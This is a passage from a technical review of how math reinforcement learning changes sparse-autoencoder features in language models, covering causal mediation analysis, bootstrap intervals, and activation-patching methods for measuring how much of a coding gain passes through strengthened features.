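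These results should make researchers cautious about calling a feature a reasoning feature, but they don't rule out that the feature carries some of the gain. A feature that only detects or promotes the word "wait" could still lead a model to recheck its work and fix a bug. The mediated share depends on how accuracy changes when researchers return the feature to its base-model level, whatever the feature represents.

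In the one direct comparison, features chosen by their effect on the outcome did slightly better than features chosen by words. Li, Zhang and colleagues amplified each kind in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. MATH-500 accuracy rose from 63.0 percent to 64.0 percent with the word-based ReasonScore features and to 66.0 percent with their own outcome-based features. Each figure has a reported margin of error of about 0.8 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

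### Easy, medium and hard training problems

The choice of training problems can change which features grow stronger. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* examines this by sorting the MATH dataset into easy problems, which a base model solves in all eight attempts, medium problems, which it solves in some, and hard problems, which it solves in none. The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each group. The hard group can still provide a reward signal because the model makes new attempts during training and occasionally succeeds.

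To compare the copies, the researchers used a temporal sparse autoencoder. This type of dictionary takes account of the order of tokens, on the assumption that a high-level idea persists over several tokens while details such as punctuation change from one to the next. It divides its features into a high-level group and a low-level group and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}_{\text{high}}\|^2 + \|h - \hat{h}_{\text{all}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}$$

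where h is the original activation vector. The first term makes the high-level features rebuild the vector as well as they can by themselves, and the second does the same for all features together. The contrast term rewards high-level activations that are similar at neighboring tokens of one text and different between texts.

The researchers trained this dictionary of 24,576 features on layer 16 of the final checkpoint (step 58) of a fourth copy, which had learned from the full dataset. They then applied the dictionary unchanged to the other three copies, so it may be missing features that exist only in one of them, such as the hard-trained copy.

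A feature counted as strengthened if its ReasonScore rose during training, which is different from a rise in its activation. Because the score uses shares of activation, it can go up when other features weaken near reasoning words or when the feature itself becomes less active elsewhere.

For a feature to count as unique to one group of problems, its score in that group's run had to have a rank correlation above 0.55 with the training step, and its gain from early to late checkpoints had to be in the top 0.5 percent. In the other two runs, the correlation had to be below 0.30 and the gain at most half as large.

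| Training problems | Average accuracy on five math tests | Unique features | Words that the interpretable features promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 33.57 | 5 | "Lemma", "claim", "formal" |
| Medium | 38.08 | 4 | "forth", and a Chinese question template |
| Hard | 31.88 | 35 | "implies", "conclude", "assume", "maximize" |

The base model averages 30.91 percent on the same tests. Training on hard problems thus strengthened by far the most unique features but improved accuracy the least. (Another table in the study gives the hard-trained copy exactly the base model's scores on all five tests, which is probably a copying error.) Strengthening many features therefore does not imply a large gain in accuracy.

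The counts are uncertain because some features could have passed the threshold by chance. The full-data run had 29 checkpoints. If the other runs had as many and the scores varied at random, about one feature in a thousand would pass the 0.55 threshold, or roughly 25 in a dictionary of this size. The remaining conditions would eliminate some of these, but scores at neighboring checkpoints tend to be similar, which makes accidental trends more common. The 5 features for easy problems and the 4 for medium problems could easily be chance results. The researchers describe the features unique to hard problems that have no clear meaning as "most likely statistical artifacts", and they interpret only five of the 35 by name.

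Their single-problem runs, which each trained the model repeatedly on one problem, give stronger evidence because they show how the same feature changes under different training data. Feature 1411 fires on verbs such as "Multiplying" and "substituting". Its score rose steadily in training on medium problems (correlation 0.79) and tended to fall on hard ones (−0.24). Feature 24299 fires on connecting words such as "Therefore" and "so". Its score rose on hard problems (0.83) and tended to fall on easy (−0.59) and medium ones (−0.47).

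In the single-problem runs, the features that hard problems strengthened most were tied to filler and connecting words, whereas the words in the table's last row, for hard problems, look like the vocabulary of careful proof. The researchers also found many features that grew stronger whatever the training data, including ones for defining variables and stating conclusions, so the sets partly overlap.

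The strengthened set therefore depends on the math data as well as on the measure. With the same base model and the same rule, feature 1411 would belong to the set after training on medium problems but not after training on hard ones. The choice of problems can also change the size of the gain, as it did with Cheng and colleagues' two math datasets. To explain a particular coding gain, a researcher needs to identify the features that grew stronger in that same run.

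## What it means for a share of the gain to pass through features

To measure how much of the coding or logic gain passes through the strengthened features, a researcher needs to know how accurate the model would be if math training had changed only those features, or if it had changed everything except them. A list of the features does not provide either. Causal mediation analysis, which epidemiologists and social scientists developed to separate the routes by which a cause produces its effect, defines both quantities exactly.

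### From drug trials to language models

In a standard example from medicine, a drug gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which itself affects the disease. The aspirin is called a mediator, and the part of the drug's effect that passes through it is an indirect effect. The rest is a direct effect.

Social scientists had long handled such cases with path analysis, drawing arrows between variables and estimating the strength of each. *Mediation analysis with intermediate confounding* (De Stavola, Daniel and colleagues, 2014) contrasts this tradition with a newer one in epidemiology, which defines the effects without assuming a particular statistical model. The newer tradition's founding paper, *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992), showed that adjusting for the mediator, the most common way of estimating a direct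 effect, can give a biased answer.

The drug's indirect effect, through aspirin, was harder to define than its direct effect. A researcher can isolate the direct effect by holding every patient's aspirin constant, but no variable can be held constant to isolate the indirect effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; a repost of a 2001 paper) solved this with a thought experiment in which each patient is denied the drug but given as much aspirin as they would have taken on it. Any change in recovery must then come from the aspirin.

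Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the method to language models, with neurons and attention heads in place of the aspirin. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens.) They studied gender stereotypes in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1 percent and "she" about 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To find out how much of this change passes through one neuron, they kept the word "nurse" and set the neuron to the value it takes when the model reads "man".

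The treatment in that experiment is a changed word. For the coding and logic gain, the treatment is the math training, so the two conditions are two sets of weights. A test problem takes the place of the patient, and both models can attempt it.

### Four scores and two shares

Let Y(w, M_v) be the test accuracy of a model with weights w whose strengthened features have the values they take under weights v. Both w and v are 0 for the base model and 1 for the math-trained model. An invented coding test might give these four scores:

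| | Features at base-model values (M₀) | Features at math-trained values (M₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 40% | 44% |
| Math-trained weights | 43% | 50% |

The scores of 40 and 50 percent come from ordinary runs of the two models. The other two come from edited models, which run with one set of weights and the other model's values for the chosen features. (Setting these values takes some care, because the model is writing its answer at the same time.) The effects are then

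$$\text{total effect} = Y(1, M_1) - Y(0, M_0) = 50 - 40 = 10$$

$$\text{pure indirect effect} = Y(0, M_1) - Y(0, M_0) = 44 - 40 = 4$$

$$\text{total indirect effect} = Y(1, M_1) - Y(1, M_0) = 50 - 43 = 7$$

The pure indirect effect measures whether the features are enough to produce the gain. Inserting their new values into the base model produces 4 of the 10 points, an insertion share of 40 percent. Resetting the features to their old values in the math-trained model removes 7 of the 10 points, a reset share of 70 percent. This is the total indirect effect, which measures whether the features are necessary for the gain. Both shares are correct answers to how much of the gain passes through the features, so a report that gives only one has to state which it is.

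Authors use "indirect effect" for both the pure and the total version. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* uses the names "pure" and "total". Pearl's thought experiment gives the pure version because the patients don't get the drug, and Vig and colleagues use the same version. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods for neural networks, defines the indirect effect as the score of an ordinary run minus the score after changing the mediator. This is the total version if the ordinary run uses the math-trained model and the change restores the mediator to its values in the base model.

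Real results can show a similar gap. By these definitions, the thinking component in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* has a reset share of 75 percent and an insertion share of 50 percent.

Steering resembles insertion, but it can recover more of a gain than the features contributed during training, because researchers often try several steering strengths and keep the one that gives the best accuracy. Insertion instead uses the values that math training produced.

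### The part that belongs to both

The two shares differ when the features contribute more to accuracy in one model than in the other. Training can cause this by changing both how active a feature is and how strongly later layers respond to it.

One simple way to produce the four scores is to suppose that a single feature matters and that

$$\text{accuracy} = 36 + \text{activation} \times \text{response}$$

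In the base model, the feature has an activation of 1 and later layers add 4 points of accuracy per unit of activation, so accuracy is 36 + 1 × 4 = 40 percent. Training doubles the activation to 2 and raises the later layers' response to 7 points per unit, so accuracy becomes 36 + 2 × 7 = 50 percent. Inserting the new activation into the base model gives 36 + 2 × 4 = 44 percent, and restoring the old activation in the math-trained model gives 36 + 1 × 7 = 43 percent. The new activation therefore adds 4 points in the base model and 7 in the math-trained model, where later layers respond more strongly to it.

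The difference of 3 points is the interaction between the features and the other weight changes. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the general formula, which in the notation used here is

$$Y(1, M_1) - Y(0, M_1) - Y(1, M_0) + Y(0, M_0) = 50 - 44 - 43 + 40 = 3$$

VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect into Direct, Indirect, and Interactive Effects*, proposed reporting this part separately. In the example, the feature values alone add 4 points, the other weight changes alone add 3, and the combination adds another 3. Reporting all three numbers loses no information, while reporting a single share requires assigning the last 3 points to one side. Averaging the two shares gives 55 percent, which divides those points equally by convention rather than by measurement.

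Direct effects have the same two versions. The other weight changes add 3 points when the features stay at their old values (43 − 40) and 6 when the features have their new ones (50 − 44). The total effect of 10 points is therefore 3 + 7 or 6 + 4. Adding the pure direct and pure indirect effects gives only 3 + 4 = 7. Pearl proved that, in general, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change goes from math-trained to base weights with the features at their new values, which lowers the score by 6 points, so the total is 4 − (−6) = 10. In a linear system, a change and its reverse have equal and opposite effects, so the pure effects add up to the total and the two shares are equal.

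A transformer isn't linear, but the interaction can still be small. For the attention heads in GPT-2, Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect. The interaction can also account for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack the disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works without the other. If the strengthened features worked like that, both edited models would score 40 percent, the insertion share would be 0 and the reset share would be 100 percent.

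Conversely, if the new feature values and the other weight changes could each produce the full gain on their own, both edited models would score 50 percent. The insertion share would be 100 percent and the reset share 0 percent, with an interaction of −10 points. A researcher who had only reset the features would conclude that none of the gain passes through them.

Setting the features to zero gives another number. In the formula above, an activation of zero leaves both models at 36 percent, so zeroing the feature lowers the math-trained model's score by 14 points, more than the entire gain. Four of those points come from ability the base model already had. If both models score the same with the feature at zero, the other weight changes have no effect at that setting. This comparison, which holds the mediator at one chosen value in both conditions, measures what Pearl calls a controlled direct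 effect. That effect shows whether the rest of the training helps without the feature, but subtracting it from the total effect doesn't generally give the indirect effect.

### What to treat as the mediator

Any part of the gain that doesn't pass through the chosen features counts as a direct effect. This includes effects that run through other features, through the reconstruction error, or through changes in how later layers use the chosen features. A direct effect need not be simple, and it may pass through dozens of layers. The size of the share depends on which effects the researcher counts as direct.

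Mueller and colleagues compare layers, neurons and learned directions as possible boundaries. A model has few layers, so a researcher can test them all, but a layer carries so much information that an effect through it explains little. Intervening on a whole layer also often has side effects. Neurons are more precise and still easy to list, but they are often harder to interpret than learned directions, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. However, a researcher has to train another network to find learned directions. That training is partly random, so repeating it could give a different set of strengthened features and a different share.

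The share can be large for trivial reasons when the mediator is broad. Suppose the mediator is the entire residual stream after layer 14 of a 28-layer model, at every token. Giving the base model the math-trained model's values there is the same as running the first 14 layers with math-trained weights and the last 14 with base weights. The result measures how much of the gain comes from changes in the first half of the network, but it doesn't depend on what the features are. If the mediator is every neuron in the network, the indirect effect equals the total effect by definition, as Vig and colleagues point out for their own experiments.

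A narrow mediator has the opposite problem, because it can miss information that takes another route. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses the term "causal bottleneck" for a component that all the relevant information must pass through. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer is a causal bottleneck, but there is no reason to expect individual autoencoder features to be bottlenecks. The number of features should therefore appear beside the share, since 70 percent from 20 features would be a much stronger finding than 70 percent from 5,000. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features by similar amounts would show how much such an edit lowers accuracy regardless of which features it changes.

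### Why the shares of separate features don't add up

The separate shares of features in a set need not add up to their joint share. In the invented example, resetting the whole set removes 7 points of the gain, a joint share of 70 percent. If the set contains two features that can substitute for each other, resetting either one alone might remove only 1 point. Their separate shares would then be 10 percent each, or 20 percent together. If instead both features are needed at the same step, resetting either one might remove 6 points, because the other is of little use by itself. Their separate shares would then be 60 percent each, or 120 percent together.

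Vig and colleagues compared the sum of the neurons' separate indirect effects with the effect of changing all the neurons at once in five sizes of GPT-2.

| | Distil | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate effects | 6.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Joint effect | 130.9 | 112.3 | 116.0 | 96.9 | 225.2 |

The neurons' joint effect is between 19 and 78 times the sum of their separate effects, and Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons amplify one another. But part of the difference could come from the scale they use, which measures relative changes in a ratio. If 100 neurons each independently raise the ratio by 4.7 percent, their separate effects sum to 4.7, but together they multiply the ratio by about 99, which is a joint effect of 98. Vig and colleagues report that their findings hold under other measures, so the scale may not be the whole explanation.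 Accuracy in percentage points has a different problem, because it can't go above 100 percent or below zero.

For attention heads, the sum of separate effects differed from the joint effect by only 0.7 to 11.3 percent. So within the same models, separate effects can be nearly additive for one kind of component and far from additive for another. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for features that math training strengthened.

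Redundancy is the harder problem, because it can hide a feature's effect completely. Mueller gives the example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Networks also have backup components, which become active only after a researcher disables the main one. Mueller recommends both removing components where they are active and injecting them where they are not. For strengthened features, this means measuring both the reset share and the insertion share. He adds that nobody had yet demonstrated truly simultaneous redundancy in large language models, where several components more often each add a measurable part of an effect.

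Features in different layers create another kind of overlap. Suppose a strengthened feature in layer 6 raises a strengthened feature in layer 20, which improves the code. Resetting the early feature also lowers the late one, so resetting either one might remove the same 7 points, and adding the two results would count those points twice. Pearl defined path-specific effects for such cases. They measure the influence along one chosen route while every other route stays at its reference value. This isolates a narrower effect, but it requires an edit at each branch of the network instead of one edit per feature.

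Some shares are negative. If resetting a feature raises the math-trained model's accuracy from 50 to 52 percent, the feature's reset share is −20 percent, and the rest of the training must account for 120 percent of the gain. Many neurons and attention heads in Vig and colleagues' experiments also reduced the overall effect. In GPT-2 small, 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of all 144, since most of the others contributed little or reduced it. In teaching slides, Queen's University (2024) attributes negative shares and shares above 100 percent to direct and indirect effects with opposite signs, and advises students not to use the share by itself as evidence for or against mediation.

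Effects with opposite signs can also make a strengthened feature look more important than it is. Mueller retells a philosophers' example in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder did not save the hiker. Math training could do something similar if it made a model write longer programs with more errors and also strengthened a feature that helps correct them. The model might score 40 percent both before and after training, and resetting the feature might lower the trained model's score to 33 percent. The strengthened feature would then add 7 points even though training produced no overall gain.

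The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the joint effect of a set of features among them, so their separate contributions add up to that effect (70 percent of the gain in the example) and not to 100 percent of the gain. It averages each feature's contribution over every order in which a researcher could reset the features. An exact calculation runs the test once for each possible subset, so ten features need 1,024 runs.

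Measuring the effect of a whole set of features takes only the four runs in the first table. Searching feature by feature takes far more computation. Testing each of the 12,288 features in Du and colleagues' dictionary on 500 problems would require more than six million answers, each possibly thousands of tokens long. For this reason, Li, Zhang and colleagues consider exact mediation analysis impractical for long solutions, and their outcome-based scores approximate it linearly. This approximation can help narrow down the candidates, but the share itself should still come from edited runs because, as Mueller and colleagues note, gradient-based estimates don't establish that the outcome depends on the component.

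### How uncertain the share is

If the invented test has 500 problems with one answer each, and the two ordinary scores are independent, the standard error of the gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{500} + \frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{500}} \approx 0.031$$

or 3.1 percentage points. The 95 percent interval is 1.96 times as wide on each side, so the gain is 10 points plus or minus about 6. The pure indirect effect of 4 points has nearly the same margin, which means that it could be zero. The interaction depends on all four scores and has a margin of almost 9 points, about three times its size.

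Dividing one uncertain number by another increases the uncertainty. If every run used different problems, the reset share of 70 percent would have an interval from about 12 to 151 percent, which would rule out hardly any claim about the features. The invented gain is close to the 10.9 points that Huan and colleagues measured on LiveCodeBench, so it is not artificially small.

The usual remedy is to give all four models the same problems and compare them problem by problem. Problems that every model solves or every model fails don't contribute to the differences. Suppose the math-trained model solves 80 problems that the base model failed and fails 30 that the base model solved. The net gain is 50 problems, or 10 points, as before, but the margin of error for the paired difference is about 4 points instead of 6.

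A paired bootstrap extends this to the share:

1. For each problem, record whether each of the four models solved it.
2. Draw 500 problems at random from the 500, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Each drawn problem brings all four of its results with it.
3. Calculate the total effect, both indirect effects and both shares from the drawn problems.
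4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the values for each quantity.

Step 2 makes the bootstrap paired. If a draw includes many problems that only the math-trained model can solve, the total effect and the indirect effects tend to rise together, so their ratio varies less than either does. Drawing problems separately for each model would lose this correlation.

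To continue the example, suppose that resetting the features makes the math-trained model fail 50 problems it had solved, 42 of them among its 80 new successes, and solve 15 problems it had failed, 10 of them among its 30 new failures. The net loss is 35 problems, or 7 points. With these counts, the bootstrap interval for the reset share runs from roughly 45 to 104 percent, much narrower than 12 to 151. This interval excludes a small share but is too wide to distinguish half of the gain from all of it.

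Adding problems narrows the confidence interval slowly, since halving its width takes four times as many. With unpaired scores, reducing the margin of error on the gain from 6 points to 2 would take about 4,700 problems. Sampling several answers per problem also narrows the interval, but the bootstrap must then resample whole problems, keeping the answers to each one together. Treating 16 answers to each of 500 problems as 8,000 independent results would make the interval far too narrow.

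If the total effect is near zero or negative in many bootstrap draws, the data don't determine a share, and only the effects in points are usable. Even a narrow interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test problems, because the bootstrap holds the math-trained model and the set of features fixed.

### Assumptions that editing removes, and those that remain

In medicine, mediation analysis is difficult mostly because it depends on quantities that nobody can observe. Robins and Greenland showed that direct and indirect effects can't be separated without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each patient receives both treatments at different times. Such a trial gives the equivalent of the scores 40 and 50, but not of 43, which would be the outcome for a treated patient with the mediator at its untreated level.

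One of the special assumptions is that the treatment and the mediator don't interact, which De Stavola and colleagues formally define as the treatment having the same effect at every level of the mediator. The invented example violates this assumption because the other weight changes add 3 points at the old feature values and 6 at the new ones. A researcher who assumed no interaction and had only the two ordinary scores could not detect the violation.

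In studies of people, researchers usually replace the missing observations with assumptions about hidden common causes. *BayesGmed*, which describes software for mediation analysis, lists four. After adjusting for the measured background variables, there must be no hidden common cause of treatment and outcome, treatment and mediator, or mediator and outcome. The treatment also must not affect any common cause of mediator and outcome. Randomizing the treatment satisfies the first two assumptions. It doesn't rule out common causes of mediator and outcome, as Columbia Public Health's *Causal Mediation* points out, because the trial usually doesn't randomize the mediator.

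That link would be a serious problem for anyone who only observed a language model. A feature might be more active on easy problems, which the model also solves more often, so its activation would predict success even if it had no influence on the answer. Editing the feature avoids this because the researcher sets its value and compares results on the same problem.

The condition that the treatment affects no common cause of the mediator and the outcome is also certain to fail in a trained model. Training changes thousands of things at once, and some of them influence both the strengthened features and the answer. In human studies, this generally makes the natural effects impossible to estimate. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* describes a substitute, which gives each person a mediator value drawn at random from the values found under one treatment.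 Researchers don't need this substitute for a language model, because they can record the base model's feature values on a particular problem and put exactly those values into the math-trained model. Vig and colleagues note that researchers can make any intervention on the same unit in a model, whereas a patient can't both receive and not receive a drug.

The estimate also assumes that the edit changes the chosen features and little else. But a dictionary with more directions than the space has dimensions can't have them all at right angles, so moving the vector along one direction changes what the encoder measures for others. The features must also mean the same thing in both models, which is doubtful if the dictionary comes from the base model alone.

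The edits must not damage the model in ways unrelated to the gain. Resetting some features while leaving the rest at their math-trained values can create a combination that neither model ever produces. Mueller mentions a pair of neurons whose values always lie on a circle. Their average is the center of the circle, a state the network never enters. If later layers respond badly to such a state, accuracy falls for a reason unrelated to the gain. This makes the reset share too high, because the damage looks like lost gain, and the insertion share too low, because the damage cancels part of the improvement. Some of the gap between 40 and 70 percent could come from this damage rather than from a true interaction.

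Finally, the treatment is a single training run. Another run on the same problems with a different random seed would produce different weights and possibly strengthen different features, so a share measured on one pair of models describes only that pair. To draw conclusions about math reinforcement learning in general, a researcher has to repeat the whole procedure, including feature selection, on several independently trained models and report how much the share varies between them.

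## Setting feature values while the model writes its answer

To score the two edited models in a mediation analysis, a researcher has to change the strengthened features at every token while the model solves a problem, then grade the answer. The result depends on the values the researcher sets. It also depends on how the experiment handles the generated text, because each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so an early edit affects the rest of the answer.

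### Zero, the average or the other model's value

An ablation can set a feature's activation to zero or to one of two other reference values. Average ablation, usually called mean ablation, uses the feature's mean activation over a collection of texts. Base-value ablation uses the feature's activation in the base model at the same position in the same text.

Suppose a feature marks the start of each line of Python, and the model relies on it in every program it writes. Its activation is 3.0 at the start of a line and 0 elsewhere in both models, so math training did not change it. Setting it to zero might still lower the math-trained model's accuracy from 50 to 20 percent. If the gain from training is 10 points, this feature would seem to account for 300 percent of it.

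Average ablation causes a similar error. If one token in ten starts a line, the feature's mean is 0.3, and the edit sets the feature to 0.3 at every token. The feature then no longer distinguishes the start of a line from the middle, and accuracy falls again. Base-value ablation replaces 3.0 with 3.0 and 0 with 0, so nothing changes and the feature correctly gets a share of zero.

Choosing between zero and the average can matter less than choosing between either of them and the base value. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, removed three directions that Llama-3.1-8B uses to count the characters in a line of text. On lines of 150 characters, the model's average error in placing the line break rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Replacing the count with its average did about as much harm. Both edits test whether the model uses the count, not whether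 any training improved it.

### An edit that leaves the rest of the vector alone

Once the new values are known, the edit adds only the differences to the residual stream:

$$x' = x + \sum_{f \in S} \left(z_f^{\text{new}} - z_f^{\text{old}}\right) d_f$$

As in the steering formula, S is the set of chosen features and d_f is the direction of feature f. The old value is the feature's activation in the model that is writing the answer, and the new value is the activation that replaces it. In the earlier example, where a feature rose from 0.6 to 1.4, a reset subtracts 0.8 times the feature's direction and an insertion adds the same amount.

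The formula leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. A cruder method encodes x, replaces the chosen activations, decodes the result and passes the decoded vector to the next layer. This method discards everything the dictionary failed to reproduce, which is about half of the variance for Du and colleagues' dictionary, so accuracy could collapse even if the researcher changed no features.

Setting every new value equal to the old one catches this mistake. The formula then returns x exactly, so the edited model should score the same as the ordinary one. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026), which combines the early layers of one model with the late layers of another, includes a similar check. It also runs the two unmixed models through the editing code with edits that change nothing.

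### The text carries part of the effect

Resetting a math-trained model's features might lead it to start a program with a loop where it would otherwise have written a recursive function. Every later line depends on that choice. The text written so far is therefore a second mediator, because the edited and unedited models differ partly in their current feature values and partly in the programs they are continuing.

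It can be powerful, as an experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* suggests. There, borrowing about 4 percent of the tokens recovered most of a math gain. *RAST* (2025) looked at which tokens in a reinforcement-trained model's solution a base model would have chosen anyway, and similarly proposes that the training works by shifting the probabilities of a small set of key tokens. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) kept only the strongest component of the weight changes from reinforcement learning and let the resulting model write the first tokens of a solution. The base model performed significantly better when it continued from those openings.

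*A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) covers a different kind of training, in which a model learns from its own answers without reward. On 107 MATH-500 problems, openings written by the self-trained model raised an unchanged model's accuracy from 55.37 to 69.16 percent. The improvement was largest where the unchanged model's own openings were shorter, so part of it may come from having more of the solution already written.

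A similar handover could separate the two routes for code if the model reasons in words before it writes the program. Suppose the math-trained model scores 50 percent normally and 43 percent with its features reset throughout. A researcher could then reset the features only during the reasoning and let the unedited model write the program from that text. If this version scores 45 percent, the altered reasoning text accounts for 5 of the 7 points lost, and resetting the features while the model writes the program accounts for the other 2. The program's effect can't be split in the same way, because the program is both text that the model reads and the answer that the test grades.

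### Fixed text or free writing

The simplest experiment avoids the problem by running both models over the same finished solution. The researcher records the features at every position, then runs one model again with the other model's feature values in place and measures how the probability of each next token changes. *Weight Patching* (2026) calls the general method cross-model activation patching under a fixed input, and uses it to find where in a model a piece of information starts to affect the output.

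The choice of text also matters. *Same Targets, Different Computation* starts a base model and its post-trained descendant from the same prompt, lets them write until they first prefer different next tokens, and makes the edit at that position. The comparison therefore uses text that both models would have written, at a point where training changed the preferred next token.

Setting feature values on fixed text measures only their immediate effect on the next token. That can be enough for a test with one-word answers, but for a 300-token program, we can't tell from a small change in probability at each position whether the finished program would pass its tests.

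To measure accuracy, the model has to write freely. The base model's recorded values from its own answer are no use for this, because the two answers don't line up: token 40 may be a loop header in one program and a comment in the other. The solution is to run the other model in parallel on whatever the edited model has written so far. For a reset, the steps are:

1. Give both models the same problem.
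2. Run the unedited base model on the text so far and record the activations of the chosen features at the newest position.
3. Run the math-trained model on the same text and use the edit formula to give its features those activations.
4. Let the math-trained model choose the next token, add that token to both models' text, and return to step 2 until the answer is complete.
5. Grade the answer.

Swapping the two models gives the insertion run. In both runs, "the base model's values" or "the math-trained model's values" means the values that model would have on the text written so far. With that definition, the procedure estimates the two missing scores in the mediation table, and therefore the pure and total indirect effects, which include any effects the features have by changing the text. The procedure requires running both models at once.

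*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* uses this procedure, but with eight directions per layer instead of dictionary features. The researchers found these thinking-mode directions using only the original model, Qwen3-8B, and training prompts. They tested the models in non-thinking mode on 90 competition problems, with two answers to each. Resetting lowered the trained model's accuracy from 41.1 to 24.4 percent, which gives the reset share of 75 percent. Insertion raised the original model's accuracy from 18.9 to 30.0 percent, which gives the insertion share of 50 percent.

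The edits also changed how much the models wrote. The reset shortened the trained model's answers from about 7,000 to 4,200 tokens and cut reflection words, such as "wait", from 13.0 to 3.9 per answer. Insertion lengthened the original model's answers from 2,700 to 4,500 tokens. Some of the lost and recovered accuracy may therefore come from changes in the text's length and content, which a fixed-text experiment would not have measured.

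A procedure that takes less compute also lets the model write freely, but it applies a feature setting chosen in advance, such as zero, an average or a fixed steering strength. It needs only one model and estimates that model's accuracy under the setting. This is useful for someone who wants to control the model, but it doesn't isolate what training changed, because a strengthened feature rises at some tokens and not at others.

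Li, Zhang and colleagues use a milder version, which multiplies each chosen activation by a constant factor. Multiplying the example feature's activation by 0.43 would bring it from 1.4 back to about 0.6 and leave it at zero wherever it was already zero. But if training also made the feature activate in new places, no single factor can restore the old pattern.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate a reasoning model. On existing solutions, they estimated how zeroing each of 32,768 features just before the word "wait" would change the probability of that word. They then steered the model with four of the features selected from these estimates, one at a time and at a constant setting, on 100 math problems. They had to limit the steering to the first 100 tokens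 because steering the whole answer degraded its quality. All four features made the answers longer, by 21 to 45 percent. Accuracy was 81 percent without steering, between 79 and 84 percent with three of the features, and 61 percent with the fourth. A feature's effect on the next word was therefore a poor guide to its effect on accuracy.

An edit can also stop when the model begins to write. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compares models with their thinking mode on and off on instruction-following tests. The researchers replaced activations only at the prompt tokens, then let the model write a complete new answer and graded it. For math training, the same design would estimate how much of the gain depends on how the model reads the problem. It would leave out the ways training changed the features that are active while the model writes.

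### One layer or several

When features are reset at only one layer, the later layers keep their math-trained weights and may rebuild what the reset removed. If a strengthened feature in layer 20 can use information from outside the reset feature in layer 6, resetting only the layer 6 feature will understate what the two contribute together.

Editing several layers prevents this, but each edit must account for the edits in earlier layers. Suppose the layer-20 feature has an activation of 1.5 in the math-trained model and 0.5 in the base model. After the reset in layer 6, it might already have fallen to 0.7, so it needs a further change of only −0.2 to reach 0.5. Subtracting the original difference of 1.0 would give −0.3, a value that the feature never has in either model. The researcher must therefore measure the old values layer by layer during the edited run and take the new values from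 the unedited run of the other model.

Stored computations can cause a similar error. To save time, a transformer stores two vectors, called a key and a value, for each earlier token in every layer. Its attention heads use these vectors when it writes later tokens. If the vectors were computed before the edit, the old feature values can still influence the answer. *Same Targets, Different Computation* discards the stored vectors and has the later layers recompute them from the altered feature values.

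Editing more layers makes an experiment's mediator broader. The thinking-mode experiment replaced the values of eight directions in each of 35 of the model's 36 layers, or 280 numbers per token. Its large effects don't show whether editing only a few of those layers would have been enough. The number of directions also matters. Resetting only the main direction in each layer removed 22 percent of the gain, compared with 75 percent for all eight.

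### Controls for damage

A control edit to random features measures how much accuracy falls from disturbance alone. The control features must fire about as often and as strongly as the strengthened ones, and the edit must move the vector just as far. Most dictionary features are inactive most of the time. In Du and colleagues' dictionary, 32 of 12,288 features fire at each token, so 20 features chosen without this matching would together fire about once every 19 tokens. Resetting them would change almost nothing, and nearly any set of strengthened features would seem unusually important by comparison.

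In the thinking-mode experiment, resetting eight random directions removed −3 percent of the gain, meaning that accuracy rose slightly. Resetting eight directions along which the activations vary most removed 22 percent. These more active directions are therefore the stricter control, and resetting the real directions still removed far more of the gain. It left accuracy 11.7 points lower than the stricter control did, a difference of about 2.4 standard errors if the 180 answers in each condition were independent. Random directions also transferred 10 percent of the gain to the original model, but that is only four more correct answers out of 180.

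Another control edits the same features but takes their values from a different source. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) takes activations from a run in which the model reasons step by step and puts them into a run in which it answers directly. Activations from a different question still helped, but less than those from the same question, so part of the effect was general and part was specific to the problem. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) requires the real edit to outperform two controls: values from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, and edits to an equal number of random attention heads. For strengthened features, using the base model's values from another coding problem would test whether the exact values matter or whether any similar change lowers accuracy.

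The last control is a task that math training neither improved nor harmed, such as recalling capital cities. If resetting the features lowers the score by 7 points on code and 6 on capital cities, most of the loss on code is probably damage. If only the code score falls, damage is a less likely explanation, though programs may be easier to disrupt than one-word answers.

### Months of the year

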